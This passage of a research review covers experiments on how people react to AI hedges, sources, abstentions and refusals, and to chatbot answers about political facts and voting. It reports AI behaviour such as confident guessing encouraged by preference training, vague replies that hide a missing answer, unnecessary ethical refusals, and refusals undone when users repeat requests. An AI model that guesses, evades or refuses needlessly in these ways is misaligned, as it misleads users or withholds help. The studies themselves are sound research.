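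These results don't rule out better displays. The researchers deliberately used confidence estimates from current methods without adjusting them, and models are often confident even when they are wrong. Each level of detail also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design, so the study can't separate their effects from the effect of detail.

### What citations and explanations do

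A citation can raise trust before anyone opens it. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links raised trust slightly, by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. A stricter statistical test put the probability of a result that large arising by chance at 3%. For some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, and people trusted those answers just as much. This suggests that few people noticed, though their trust may still have been reasonable, because a broken link doesn't make a claim false and the other links still worked.

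The answer about inflation is a clearer case of misplaced trust. Google's AI had recommended more government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Adding the links made people trust this answer more, although one of them could have revealed the error.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted an AI's answers. Kim also led the medical experiment on hedges. In this study, 308 Americans answered hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta gave them answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and three links. The links were real and relevant, and most led to accurate information.

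| Theta's reply | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

Two of the gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, which is the pattern a useful warning should produce. Sources increased the gap by 16 points without an explanation and by about 8 with one. The smaller figure is more relevant to chatbots, which usually explain their answers.

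Leaving out the explanation would reduce overreliance further, but people would also lose some right answers. With Theta right half the time, people gave 53% correct answers with sources alone and 52% with both sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted the same way, they would have got 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. A company with an accurate chatbot therefore has good reason to keep explanations, even though they make its remaining errors more convincing.

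People often accepted wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted them. In one reply, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time with these explanations and 83% of the time with consistent ones. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers.

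### How often people check

Most of the 1,000 people in Warren and colleagues' survey said they check AI answers at least sometimes. Only 39 said they never do, and 14 said they always do. They most often look for more information online, review the AI's sources or see what other people have said about the topic. Asking the AI how confident it is was one of the least common methods.

People want warnings more on some topics than on others. Asked whether it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, 79% said so for health advice, 72% for financial planning and 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. Voting information fell between financial planning and everyday needs. In addition, 39% said they double-check when a subject is important or high stakes.

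In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, people opened at least one link in only 26% of the replies that had any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time. The rate was 64% in a preliminary study where 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, though being observed may have made them more careful. Among people who saw no uncertainty display in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, the rate was 56%, but that interface put the checking tools next to every answer.

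None of these checking rates reaches the 71% needed to favor flagging doubtful answers over withholding them in the earlier example of 100 answers. That threshold assumes that voters who don't check act on the flagged answers anyway. But these rates cover all answers, with or without warnings, and people may check more when they see a warning. Participants in the medical experiment did check more when they saw first-person hedges, but they still reported searching the web for only about a third of the hedged answers.

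Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees explained why they don't check. One said she would skip the sources if she was in a rush, and another had followed links to websites that didn't exist. They preferred short excerpts that showed which part of a source supported each claim. Such excerpts could save voters time, but even an accurate excerpt could come from an outdated page.

### A source or a confidence figure

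A good source can lead people to doubt an AI's answer and also give them the right one. A confidence score can only do the first, and a poor score does neither. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. When the team and the AI disagreed, choosing by the model's confidence was about as accurate as guessing. In another part of the game, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team silenced it for the rest of the game.

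Specific evidence was more useful. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited particular clues from the question. But agreement between sources could mislead them. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A voter who asks two chatbots about a deadline could be misled in the same way, especially if both have learned the old rule.

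The share of inaccurate answers fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament, which Gor and colleagues attribute to practice. Players saw how each AI performed and could choose new partners between games, whereas a voter may ask a chatbot about registration once every few years and never learn how far to trust its confidence.

None of these experiments compared a good source with a well-calibrated confidence figure on the same questions, so the closest evidence comes from separate studies. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's calibrated probability raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, adding sources to explained answers raised accuracy from 48% to 52%. The gains are similar, but the tasks and the AI's accuracy were too different for a fair comparison. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, where everyone already had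 links, adding uncertainty information brought no gain.

People took longer when answers included sources. The table gives the average effect of adding sources across everyone in Kim and colleagues' experiment, including people who never opened a link.

| Sources added to | Extra time per question | Extra correct answers per 100 questions | Extra time per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21 seconds | 8 | About 4 minutes |
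| Answer and explanation | 18 seconds | 4 | About 8 minutes |

People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. When Theta was wrong, 37% of those who opened a link gave the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. The links may have helped less than this difference suggests, because the people who opened them may have been more careful to begin with. Even among those who opened a link, 63% kept the wrong answer, so the simple model of checking, in which one look always produces the right answer, was too optimistic for these questions.

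A source link may work better for a registration deadline than for some of Kim and colleagues' questions, which required people to find two figures and compare them, because a state election website can give the deadline in a single line. Voters could quickly check a link straight to that line, and a reliable confidence signal beside it could tell them when they most need to open it. The well-aimed searches with the step-by-step diagram hint that people would respond to such a signal, but none of these experiments paired a signal of proven accuracy with a link to the exact fact in doubt.

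## Experiments on refusals: how people respond when the AI does not answer

Instead of adding a hedge, label or link to its answer, a chatbot can decline to answer. Researchers have mostly studied how people feel about refusals, and much less what they do next.

### Right answers, false answers and no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared all three outcomes in one experiment. Each of 599 Americans read an AI's replies to 18 general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum and whether lawyers may lie for a client. The researchers left out political questions. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer and a believable false answer to every question, each two sentences long.

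When the AI gave no answer, it wrote "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same words. For some groups, it added that it had found conflicting information or too little relevant information. Nahar and colleagues call these replies refusals, but they are abstentions, because the reasons given concern a lack of knowledge rather than a rule against answering.

One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four each. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. The overall averages for three of the groups are calculated from the other columns.

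| Group | Right answers | False answers | Abstentions | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

People liked right answers best, then false ones, then abstentions. The gap between a false answer and an unexplained abstention was more than twice the gap between a right answer and a false one.

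Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at about 3.9 on a five-point scale and false ones at about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people may prefer an incorrect answer to none even when they recognise it as less accurate. But 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so people doubted the false answers without knowing that they were false. The experiment shows that people prefer an answer they half believe to no answer, but not that they would choose an answer they knew was false.

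### When explanations helped

Explaining abstentions raised satisfaction with them by 0.68 points when people saw two, but by only 0.18 points when they saw four, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the reasons began to sound like stock excuses, since people who saw four abstentions read each reason twice. Nahar and colleagues did test whether explanations worked by making the AI seem more confident, and found no evidence that they did.

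Abstentions were far less popular than false answers, even when the AI explained why it didn't answer. A chatbot that often can't find a deadline therefore won't satisfy voters just by explaining why.

### No extra credit for caution

People did not trust a system's answers more when it sometimes declined to answer, although declining might suggest that it answers only when it is sure. They rated its correct answers about as accurate whether or not it also abstained, and the same was true of its false answers.

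Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users don't automatically see caution as discernment. But the abstentions in this experiment showed no discernment, because they replaced true and false answers equally. Half the remaining answers were false in every group, so people would have been mistaken to trust them more. A chatbot that abstained mainly when it would have been wrong would deserve more trust in its remaining answers, but the experiment can't show whether people would give it that trust. The result offers some reassurance about the implied truth effect, because people didn't treat an answer as verified just because the AI had declined other questions.

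People disliked the abstentions, but this did little harm to their opinion of the system. After the 18 replies, they rated it on 13 measures, including trustworthiness, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again. The system that always answered scored only 0.09 points higher than the others on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ratings varied with people's need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. The researchers measured it with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People one standard deviation above average on this trait gave 3.64 to the system that always answered and about 3.23 to the others. People one standard deviation below average gave it 3.06 and the others 3.30, though that difference could be due to chance.

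People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling right answers from false ones. They rated right answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. The users who most like a chatbot that always answers may therefore be misled most often by its errors. A company that removed abstentions to please them would expose them to more errors.

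### The reason for declining

People object more when an AI declines to answer because of a rule than when it declines because it lacks the knowledge. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt and pick the better one or call a tie. A trained classifier sorted the replies by whether they declined to answer and why. The last column adjusts for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt.

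| Type of reply | Wins overall | Wins against an ordinary reply | Adjusted change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | – | – |
| Answer that states a limitation | 30% | 25% | −10 points |
| No answer, for lack of ability or information | 16% | 13% | −21 points |
| No answer, on ethical grounds | 8% | 4% | −37 points |

An answer that states a limitation is close to a hedge. In one example from the study, the AI can't predict a football team's line-up for certain but suggests a likely one. Such replies lost less than half as much support as abstentions did, so a company that cares about ratings has more reason to hedge a doubtful date than to withhold it.

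Some of the penalty for declining is fair, because people should prefer a good answer to a refusal, though the votes don't record whether the winning answer was correct. Many of the ethical refusals may also have been unnecessary, since a moderation filter had flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to them. Refusals did better when the filter had flagged the prompt, winning 11% of votes compared with 7%.

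### How to decline

The wording of a refusal can make it less frustrating. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, studied several ways of turning down a request, with about 105 participants. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, participants found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. In Pasch's data, abstentions that stayed closer to the user's question also won slightly more votes, though longer ones didn't. People would therefore probably respond a little better to "I can't find Virginia's current deadline" than to "I can't answer that."

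The most popular way of declining would be a poor choice for voters. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful, depending on the motive the researchers assigned. The replies took one of five forms:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer of related information instead
- a vague reply with no sign that the AI was declining
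- a full answer.

People rated full answers highest and flat refusals lowest. Vague replies, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two types of response fell in between. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it pleases people without giving them dangerous details.

A vague reply to a dangerous request withholds information on purpose. But if a voter asks for a registration deadline, a vague reply such as "Deadlines vary by state, so it's a good idea to register early" can sound helpful while hiding that the model doesn't have the date. The voter may not realise that they still need to look it up. A reply that admits the model doesn't have the date and links to the state's website resembles the related-information reply, which people rated lower.

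### What ratings teach a model

User ratings can affect how chatbots behave, as well as measure customer satisfaction, because companies use human preferences to train them. In a common method, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer a false answer to no answer, this training can reward guessing.

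The average satisfaction ratings from Nahar and colleagues show how strong that pressure could be. In the earlier voter example, where a right answer was worth 1 and no answer was worth 0, a false answer was worth −4. On the same scale, the satisfaction ratings make a false answer worth about +0.7 compared with an unexplained abstention. A model that maximised satisfaction would therefore always answer, even if it were certain to be wrong.

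The earlier chatbot, which got 88 of 100 answers right, shows the conflict. It can give all 100 answers or withhold the 20 it flagged as doubtful. The satisfaction figures below are based on ratings from the group with no abstentions and the groups with four abstentions, a rate of 22%.

| What the chatbot does | Average satisfaction | Value to voters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 questions | 3.68 | 40 |
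| Withholds 20 without explanation | 3.22 | 65 |
| Withholds 20 with an explanation | 3.28 | 65 |

Withholding doubtful answers leaves voters better off but less satisfied. To correct this by penalizing errors, a developer would have to subtract about 12 points for each false answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the model to answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

Reward models don't match average satisfaction as closely, but they show a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several and found that all of them scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed uncertainty. When the right answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to avoid hedging as well as abstaining.

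Replacing human raters with AI ones may not help. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges were more favourable than people towards ethical refusals, but not towards refusals based on the system's limits. An AI judge might therefore rate a rule-based refusal to discuss elections more favourably than a person would, but not an honest "I don't know".

Like human ratings, training on problems with checkable answers contributes to models' failure to abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that such training usually gives abstention no advantage over a wrong answer. The paper tested 11 leading models that were told how many points they would lose for an error and were allowed to abstain. They almost never abstained, even when the penalty rose from 1 point to 100. Kalai and colleagues' models responded somewhat more to stated penalties, though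 still too little.

Developers can correct reward models directly. The method in *One Bias After Another* reduced the bias in every model tested. Afterwards, the models still preferred direct answers on questions where they could identify the right one, and preferred uncertain answers where they couldn't. That is close to what a voter needs, because a reward model that always preferred hedging would train a chatbot to hedge even on deadlines it has right.

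### Is satisfaction the right measure?

A voter whom a chatbot spares from a false deadline may still be annoyed at getting no date. Nahar and colleagues asked "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", and someone who got no answer could reasonably give it a 1 while being glad that the AI didn't guess. The researchers also asked what people thought of refusals in general. The statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information averaged 4.12 out of 5. (The paper marks the item as reverse-scored, so this means strong agreement only if the average comes from before the reversal.)

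The timing of the ratings also matters. People rated each reply immediately, before a false answer could harm them, and the researchers told them about the false answers only at the end. A voter who learns at the polls that a chatbot gave the wrong date would probably rate the answer much lower, but the chatbot's maker may already have counted the original rating.

A false answer can also do harm that its reader doesn't notice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know something, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. A voter who gets a wrong date might be satisfied with it and stop looking. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, where half the AI's answers were wrong, people who saw those answers without hedges did worse than people who had no AI.

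The objection is strong, but dissatisfaction still matters. When a chatbot declines to give a deadline, people have to look for it elsewhere, and that effort is wasted if the chatbot had the right date. Half the abstentions in Nahar and colleagues' experiment replaced answers that would have been right. Satisfaction ratings reflect this effort but badly underestimate the harm of a false answer. Developers can use them to choose between two honest ways of declining. To decide whether a chatbot should decline at all, they also need to know how often its answers are wrong and what happens to people who act on the wrong ones.

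Dissatisfied users can also leave, which puts pressure on companies regardless of how reliable the ratings are. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) note in *User preferences for large language model refusals* that refusals can affect which models people choose. A company that trains its chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something may lose users to a competitor whose chatbot guesses.

### Where people turn next

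Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether people continue chatting after an AI declines to answer. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model may answer a prompt once and decline a nearly identical one later. By comparing such cases in public chat logs, Kireyev could separate the effect of the reply from that of the prompt. For one model, Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the drop was only 3 points after adjustment for the prompt. People who sent risky prompts often left early whatever the model replied.

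Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, declining to answer reduced the share of people who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and was about 10 points for the January 2024 version.

Some people stayed and tried again. In conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Many users also sent an empty message, which made the model try again and often give what it had just refused. A voter who presses a chatbot for a deadline could likewise get the guess it first withheld, so abstaining protects people only if the model keeps abstaining when they ask again.

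These conversations are weak evidence of how voters respond to refusals. Kireyev studied only prompts with some sign of risk, on websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and some of the persistent users were probably trying to break the model's rules. The logs also don't record what users did after leaving the chatbot. Someone who stopped writing may have given up, asked another chatbot, or opened the state election website, which would be a good outcome.

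Interviews about AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research, hint at how people respond when an AI does not answer. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), one user called its "I don't know" replies very useful. Another said that if they kept coming, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A third thought the assistant should do what an honest person does and suggest where else to look. A voter who turned to Google might find the official date, or an AI summary with the same mistake.

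None of these studies tracked whether people found the right answer after the AI declined to give one. An experiment could test this by giving voters a question about an election deadline, having the AI decline to answer and link to the state's website, and then recording the date each voter settles on.

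## Experiments on AI answers about political facts

Researchers have tested AI answers about political headlines, policies, ballot measures and election rumours, but hardly any of the studies varied how certain the AI sounded. The best evidence on expressed uncertainty comes from an experiment in which an AI fact-checker happened to give uncertain answers about most of the true news.

### An unsure fact-checker

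In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines about US politics. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. For each task, one group saw only the headlines, a second also saw a fact check from ChatGPT 3.5 below each one, and a third could open that fact check with a button. The researchers ran these groups in March 2023 and, at reviewers' request, added a group in 2024 that saw human fact checks.

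ChatGPT was much better at spotting false headlines than at confirming true ones. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. When unsure, it often said the claim was possible and added "I don't have any information on whether this has happened or not". Such replies are closer to abstentions than to hedges because they give no verdict.

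The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered it by 4.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact checks raised it by 18 points, almost entirely because people believed more of the true headlines.

An exploratory analysis compared people who saw ChatGPT's fact checks with those who saw only headlines.

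| Headline and ChatGPT's reply | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | No clear change | +11 points |
| True, unsure | 13 | No clear change | No clear change |
| True, called false | 4 | −13 points | No clear change |
| False, called false | 18 | No clear change | No clear change |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9 points | +10 points |

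Both clear changes in belief were harmful, and together they account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The rise in belief in false headlines is based on only two headlines, so it may be specific to those stories.

The 13 unsure replies to true headlines had a less obvious drawback. Human fact checks helped mainly by confirming true news, which ChatGPT did for only three headlines. The comparison favors the human fact checks, which were always right and which people saw a year or more later. ChatGPT's measured accuracy also depends on how one counts unsure replies. *Beyond AI advice*, which reuses these data, counts them all as errors and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, but 84% of the 25 verdicts ChatGPT did give were right.

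Letting people choose whether to see the fact checks didn't improve discernment either. About half opened the fact checks for most headlines, and the other half opened only a few. People who opened a fact check that correctly labeled a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. They may have opened fact checks mostly for stories they already believed, so this doesn't show that the fact checks backfired. But if a chatbot showed its confidence only after a click, the people who most needed to see it might not click, or might ignore what they read.

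### How doubt can raise belief in a falsehood

In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges about the AI's own answer made people less likely to accept that answer. ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about whether it could check somebody else's claim, and readers can take that as a reason to believe the claim.

Belief may have risen in the false headlines ChatGPT was unsure about partly because it called 22 of the 40 headlines false. A reader who went through them all may have concluded that it would have called any other false story false too. That inference would have been sound, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true, compared with four of the 22 it called false. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have identified the false stories because they were older, while many of the true ones were too recent to be in its training data. But the same reasoning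 should also have raised belief in the 13 true headlines, and that belief didn't clearly rise.

The word "possible" may also have misled people. In the research on probability words described earlier, people took it to mean 42% on average. A reader who had given a far-fetched story a 20% chance of being true might raise that estimate after ChatGPT called it possible. A reader who already found a story plausible would have no reason to raise theirs, which could explain why belief in the true headlines didn't increase. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and DeVerna and colleagues point out that in earlier research people could take an uncertain fact check to mean that the claim was false.

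A chatbot could avoid some of this ambiguity by separating the information it has about the claim from what it has checked. Readers have less reason to believe a rumour if the chatbot says "I found no reports of this from after my information ends" than if it says "It is possible".

### Newer fact-checkers

Better tools can remove much of a chatbot's uncertainty. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested live chatbots that people could question as much as they liked, and found that the chatbots helped people tell true headlines from false ones. The researchers suspect their result differs from DeVerna and colleagues' for three reasons: they set up their chatbots for fact-checking with web search, they used only headlines from the previous six months, and people held real conversations instead of reading screenshots. Wrong verdicts still significantly influenced what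 people believed. The researchers leave the effect of particular wordings to future work, so the result for unsure replies still needs a retest.

A newer model may give fewer verdicts. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) had five models check 61,514 claims in several languages. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of them, compared with 17% for the older GPT-3.5. It was right on 73% of the claims it did judge, and GPT-3.5 on 69%. For every 100 claims, GPT-4o therefore gave about 16 fewer right verdicts and ten fewer wrong ones than GPT-3.5 (42 right and 15 wrong, compared with 58 right and 25 wrong).

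### What people learn when chatbots answer

Researchers can study what people would lose if chatbots withheld political answers by comparing chatbots with the likely alternatives. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They first surveyed 2,499 people eligible to vote in the July 2024 general election. In the previous four weeks, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics. Of those who had used one for political information, 87% found it accurate.

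The researchers then had 1,147 UK residents research political issues with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), and the other two served as a baseline. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after doing the research.

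| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief in true statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Change in belief in false statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Average time on both research tasks | 17.9 minutes | 19.8 minutes |

Both methods left people slightly better informed, and the difference between them could be due to chance. In a separate trial, people learned roughly as much from GPT-4o when it was instructed to persuade or flatter them as they did from the ordinary version.

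Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search work equally well, but their data are too imprecise to show this. They had decided in advance that a difference of up to 0.05 on their statistical scale would be negligible, but their estimate ranges from −0.09 to 0.13. Research itself had an average effect of 0.26 on that scale, so the two methods could still differ by as much as half that effect. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey similarly found in two experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety that people who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those who used Google.

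Losing a chatbot's answer may delay someone who would search anyway by only a couple of minutes, but someone who would give up loses everything they would have learned. These participants had agreed to research a topic, so the experiments can't show how many voters would give up. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who builds AI tools for voters, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* that it is important to consider the alternative, since most voters won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. One Baltimore voter in the same story spent about an hour preparing his ballot with Claude and checking some of its links, compared with about 20 hours the previous time, without AI.

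### Chatbots built from official sources

If a chatbot withholds an answer but refers the voter to an official source, how much the voter loses depends on how easy that source is to use. Ash, Galletta and Opocher come close to measuring this in *BallotBot*. In October 2024 they asked 1,463 Californians about one of three state ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. Half could consult the official voter guide, and half could ask a chatbot that drew on the same guide. Answers to basic questions were in the first page or two of the guide's text on the measure, and answers to in-depth questions came later.

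| | Official guide | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |

A question about a registration deadline is like the basic questions, so a link to the right page might help voters as much as an answer would. But a chatbot that withheld details of how a rent-control measure works would leave people with more wrong answers, even if it sent them to the guide.

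Ash and colleagues also report that chatbot users were about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer to an in-depth question. But wrong answers overall fell by more than half, so this drop may reflect fewer mistakes rather than better judgment about which answers to doubt.

The gains had disappeared a week later, when the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz without the guide or the chatbot. That matters less for a registration deadline, which voters need to know only until they register. The chatbot also had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted.

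Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi built a chatbot that explains where US parties stand. It draws on party platforms, speeches and voter guides, and adapts to the issues each user cares about. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 people under 35 who had no party affiliation. According to Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, where Sevi teaches, the chatbot improved knowledge of party positions by about 13 percentage points on the issues that users cared about and 4 points on others. It had little effect on which party people preferred or how they planned to vote. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an early version of the research, likewise reports weaker effects on views of the parties than on knowledge. So a chatbot can teach people about party positions with little effect on how they plan to vote,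 which weakens the case for refusing all political questions.

Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used an AI voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and others used their preferred source. The AI group reported a stronger intention to vote and chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely. They also rated the guide as accurate, but these ratings don't measure whether they would have noticed an error.

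### Correcting election rumours in advance

A chatbot that avoids elections altogether also can't correct rumours about them. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested prebunking on 5,432 registered US voters just before the November 2024 election. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. GPT-4o wrote the material, and people either read it as an article or discussed it with a chatbot. A comparison group got AI-written material on unrelated topics, such as making a voting plan. Everyone then read two published articles that spread rumours, either about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on voter rolls.

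People rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. Prebunking immediately lowered agreement by 0.32 points compared with the unrelated material, and the effect was almost the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans. About a week after the first survey, with the election over, the reduction was still 0.20 points. Confidence in the national vote count rose by 0.16 points at first, but the later difference of 0.08 could be due to chance. Trust in the count changed sharply along party lines once people knew who had won, which may have hidden any remaining effect. The team's earlier study, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), used only articles and also found a lasting effect on belief in rumours and a short-lived one on confidence in elections.

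The chatbot did no better than the article at reducing belief in rumours. But the researchers assigned about 90% of people to the chatbot and only 624 to the article, so they could have detected only a large difference. Nearly a third of those assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. An election office could therefore start with a short article for a well-known rumour, because an article is cheaper and staff can check it before anyone reads it.

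These corrections had a small effect even though the AI stated them plainly and researchers had refined the instructions for writing them. Nobody has shown how much of that effect would remain if the AI hedged, for example by saying "I'm not certain, but I don't think this happened".

### What uncertainty costs in trust

Public bodies had to decide how to state uncertainty long before chatbot developers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. For unemployment, one group read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the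 range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The researchers pooled the four online experiments. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

| | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
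| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If we picked at random one person who saw a range and one who saw the number alone, the first would trust the number less about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If the first person had instead seen the uncertainty stated in words, the figure would be about 65%. Some loss of trust is appropriate, because an uncertain number deserves less trust than a certain one.

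The pattern held in an experiment on a contested subject, migration from the EU. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else. On the BBC website, a range around the unemployment rate made the rate seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust in the number or the statisticians.

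Later results are more mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists when they saw an estimate of future COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. That estimate was a forecast during a crisis, whereas van der Bles and colleagues studied facts about the past and present.

One of their results is discouraging for calibrated disclosure. Doubling or halving the range, or changing "somewhat" to "a lot" or "slightly", made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People reacted more to whether doubt was expressed than to how much. But each person saw only one level of uncertainty, so they had nothing to compare it with. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who saw several levels of confidence did tell them apart.

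A range around a statistic also differs from a chatbot's chance of being wrong. The unemployment figure is still useful if it is off by 50,000, but a registration deadline that is off by a day can keep someone from voting.

### Whether the cost defeats the purpose

Stating uncertainty as a number reduces trust too little to keep people from being informed. Expressing doubt in words reduces trust more, but probably still deprives people of less information than withholding the answer would. In the earlier example of 100 answers, withholding the 20 flagged ones would deprive voters of 11 right answers. If the chatbot hedged the 20 instead and people reacted as they did in the medical experiment, voters would reject about one extra right answer at most. Even with the much larger drop in the puzzle experiment, they would reject about four.

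The greater weakness of hedging is that it may protect people too little. If people reacted as they did in the medical experiment, hedges would stop only about one of the nine wrong answers in the flagged group from being accepted, whereas withholding would stop all nine.

This estimate covers hedges attached to an answer. Replies like ChatGPT's to the true headlines fail for a different reason, because they don't give the reader an answer.

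### The untested combination

None of these experiments gave people calibrated uncertainty about a practical voting question and then measured what they did.

| Experiment | Subject | Did the researchers vary stated uncertainty? | Latest outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | Political headlines | No, it varied with ChatGPT's replies | Belief or willingness to share, at once |
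| Luettgau and colleagues | Policy issues | No | Belief, after the research |
| Ash and colleagues | Ballot measures | No | Self-reported voting |
| Linegar and colleagues | Election rumours | No | Belief, about a week later |
| van der Bles and colleagues | Public statistics | Yes, but not an AI's confidence | Trust, at once |

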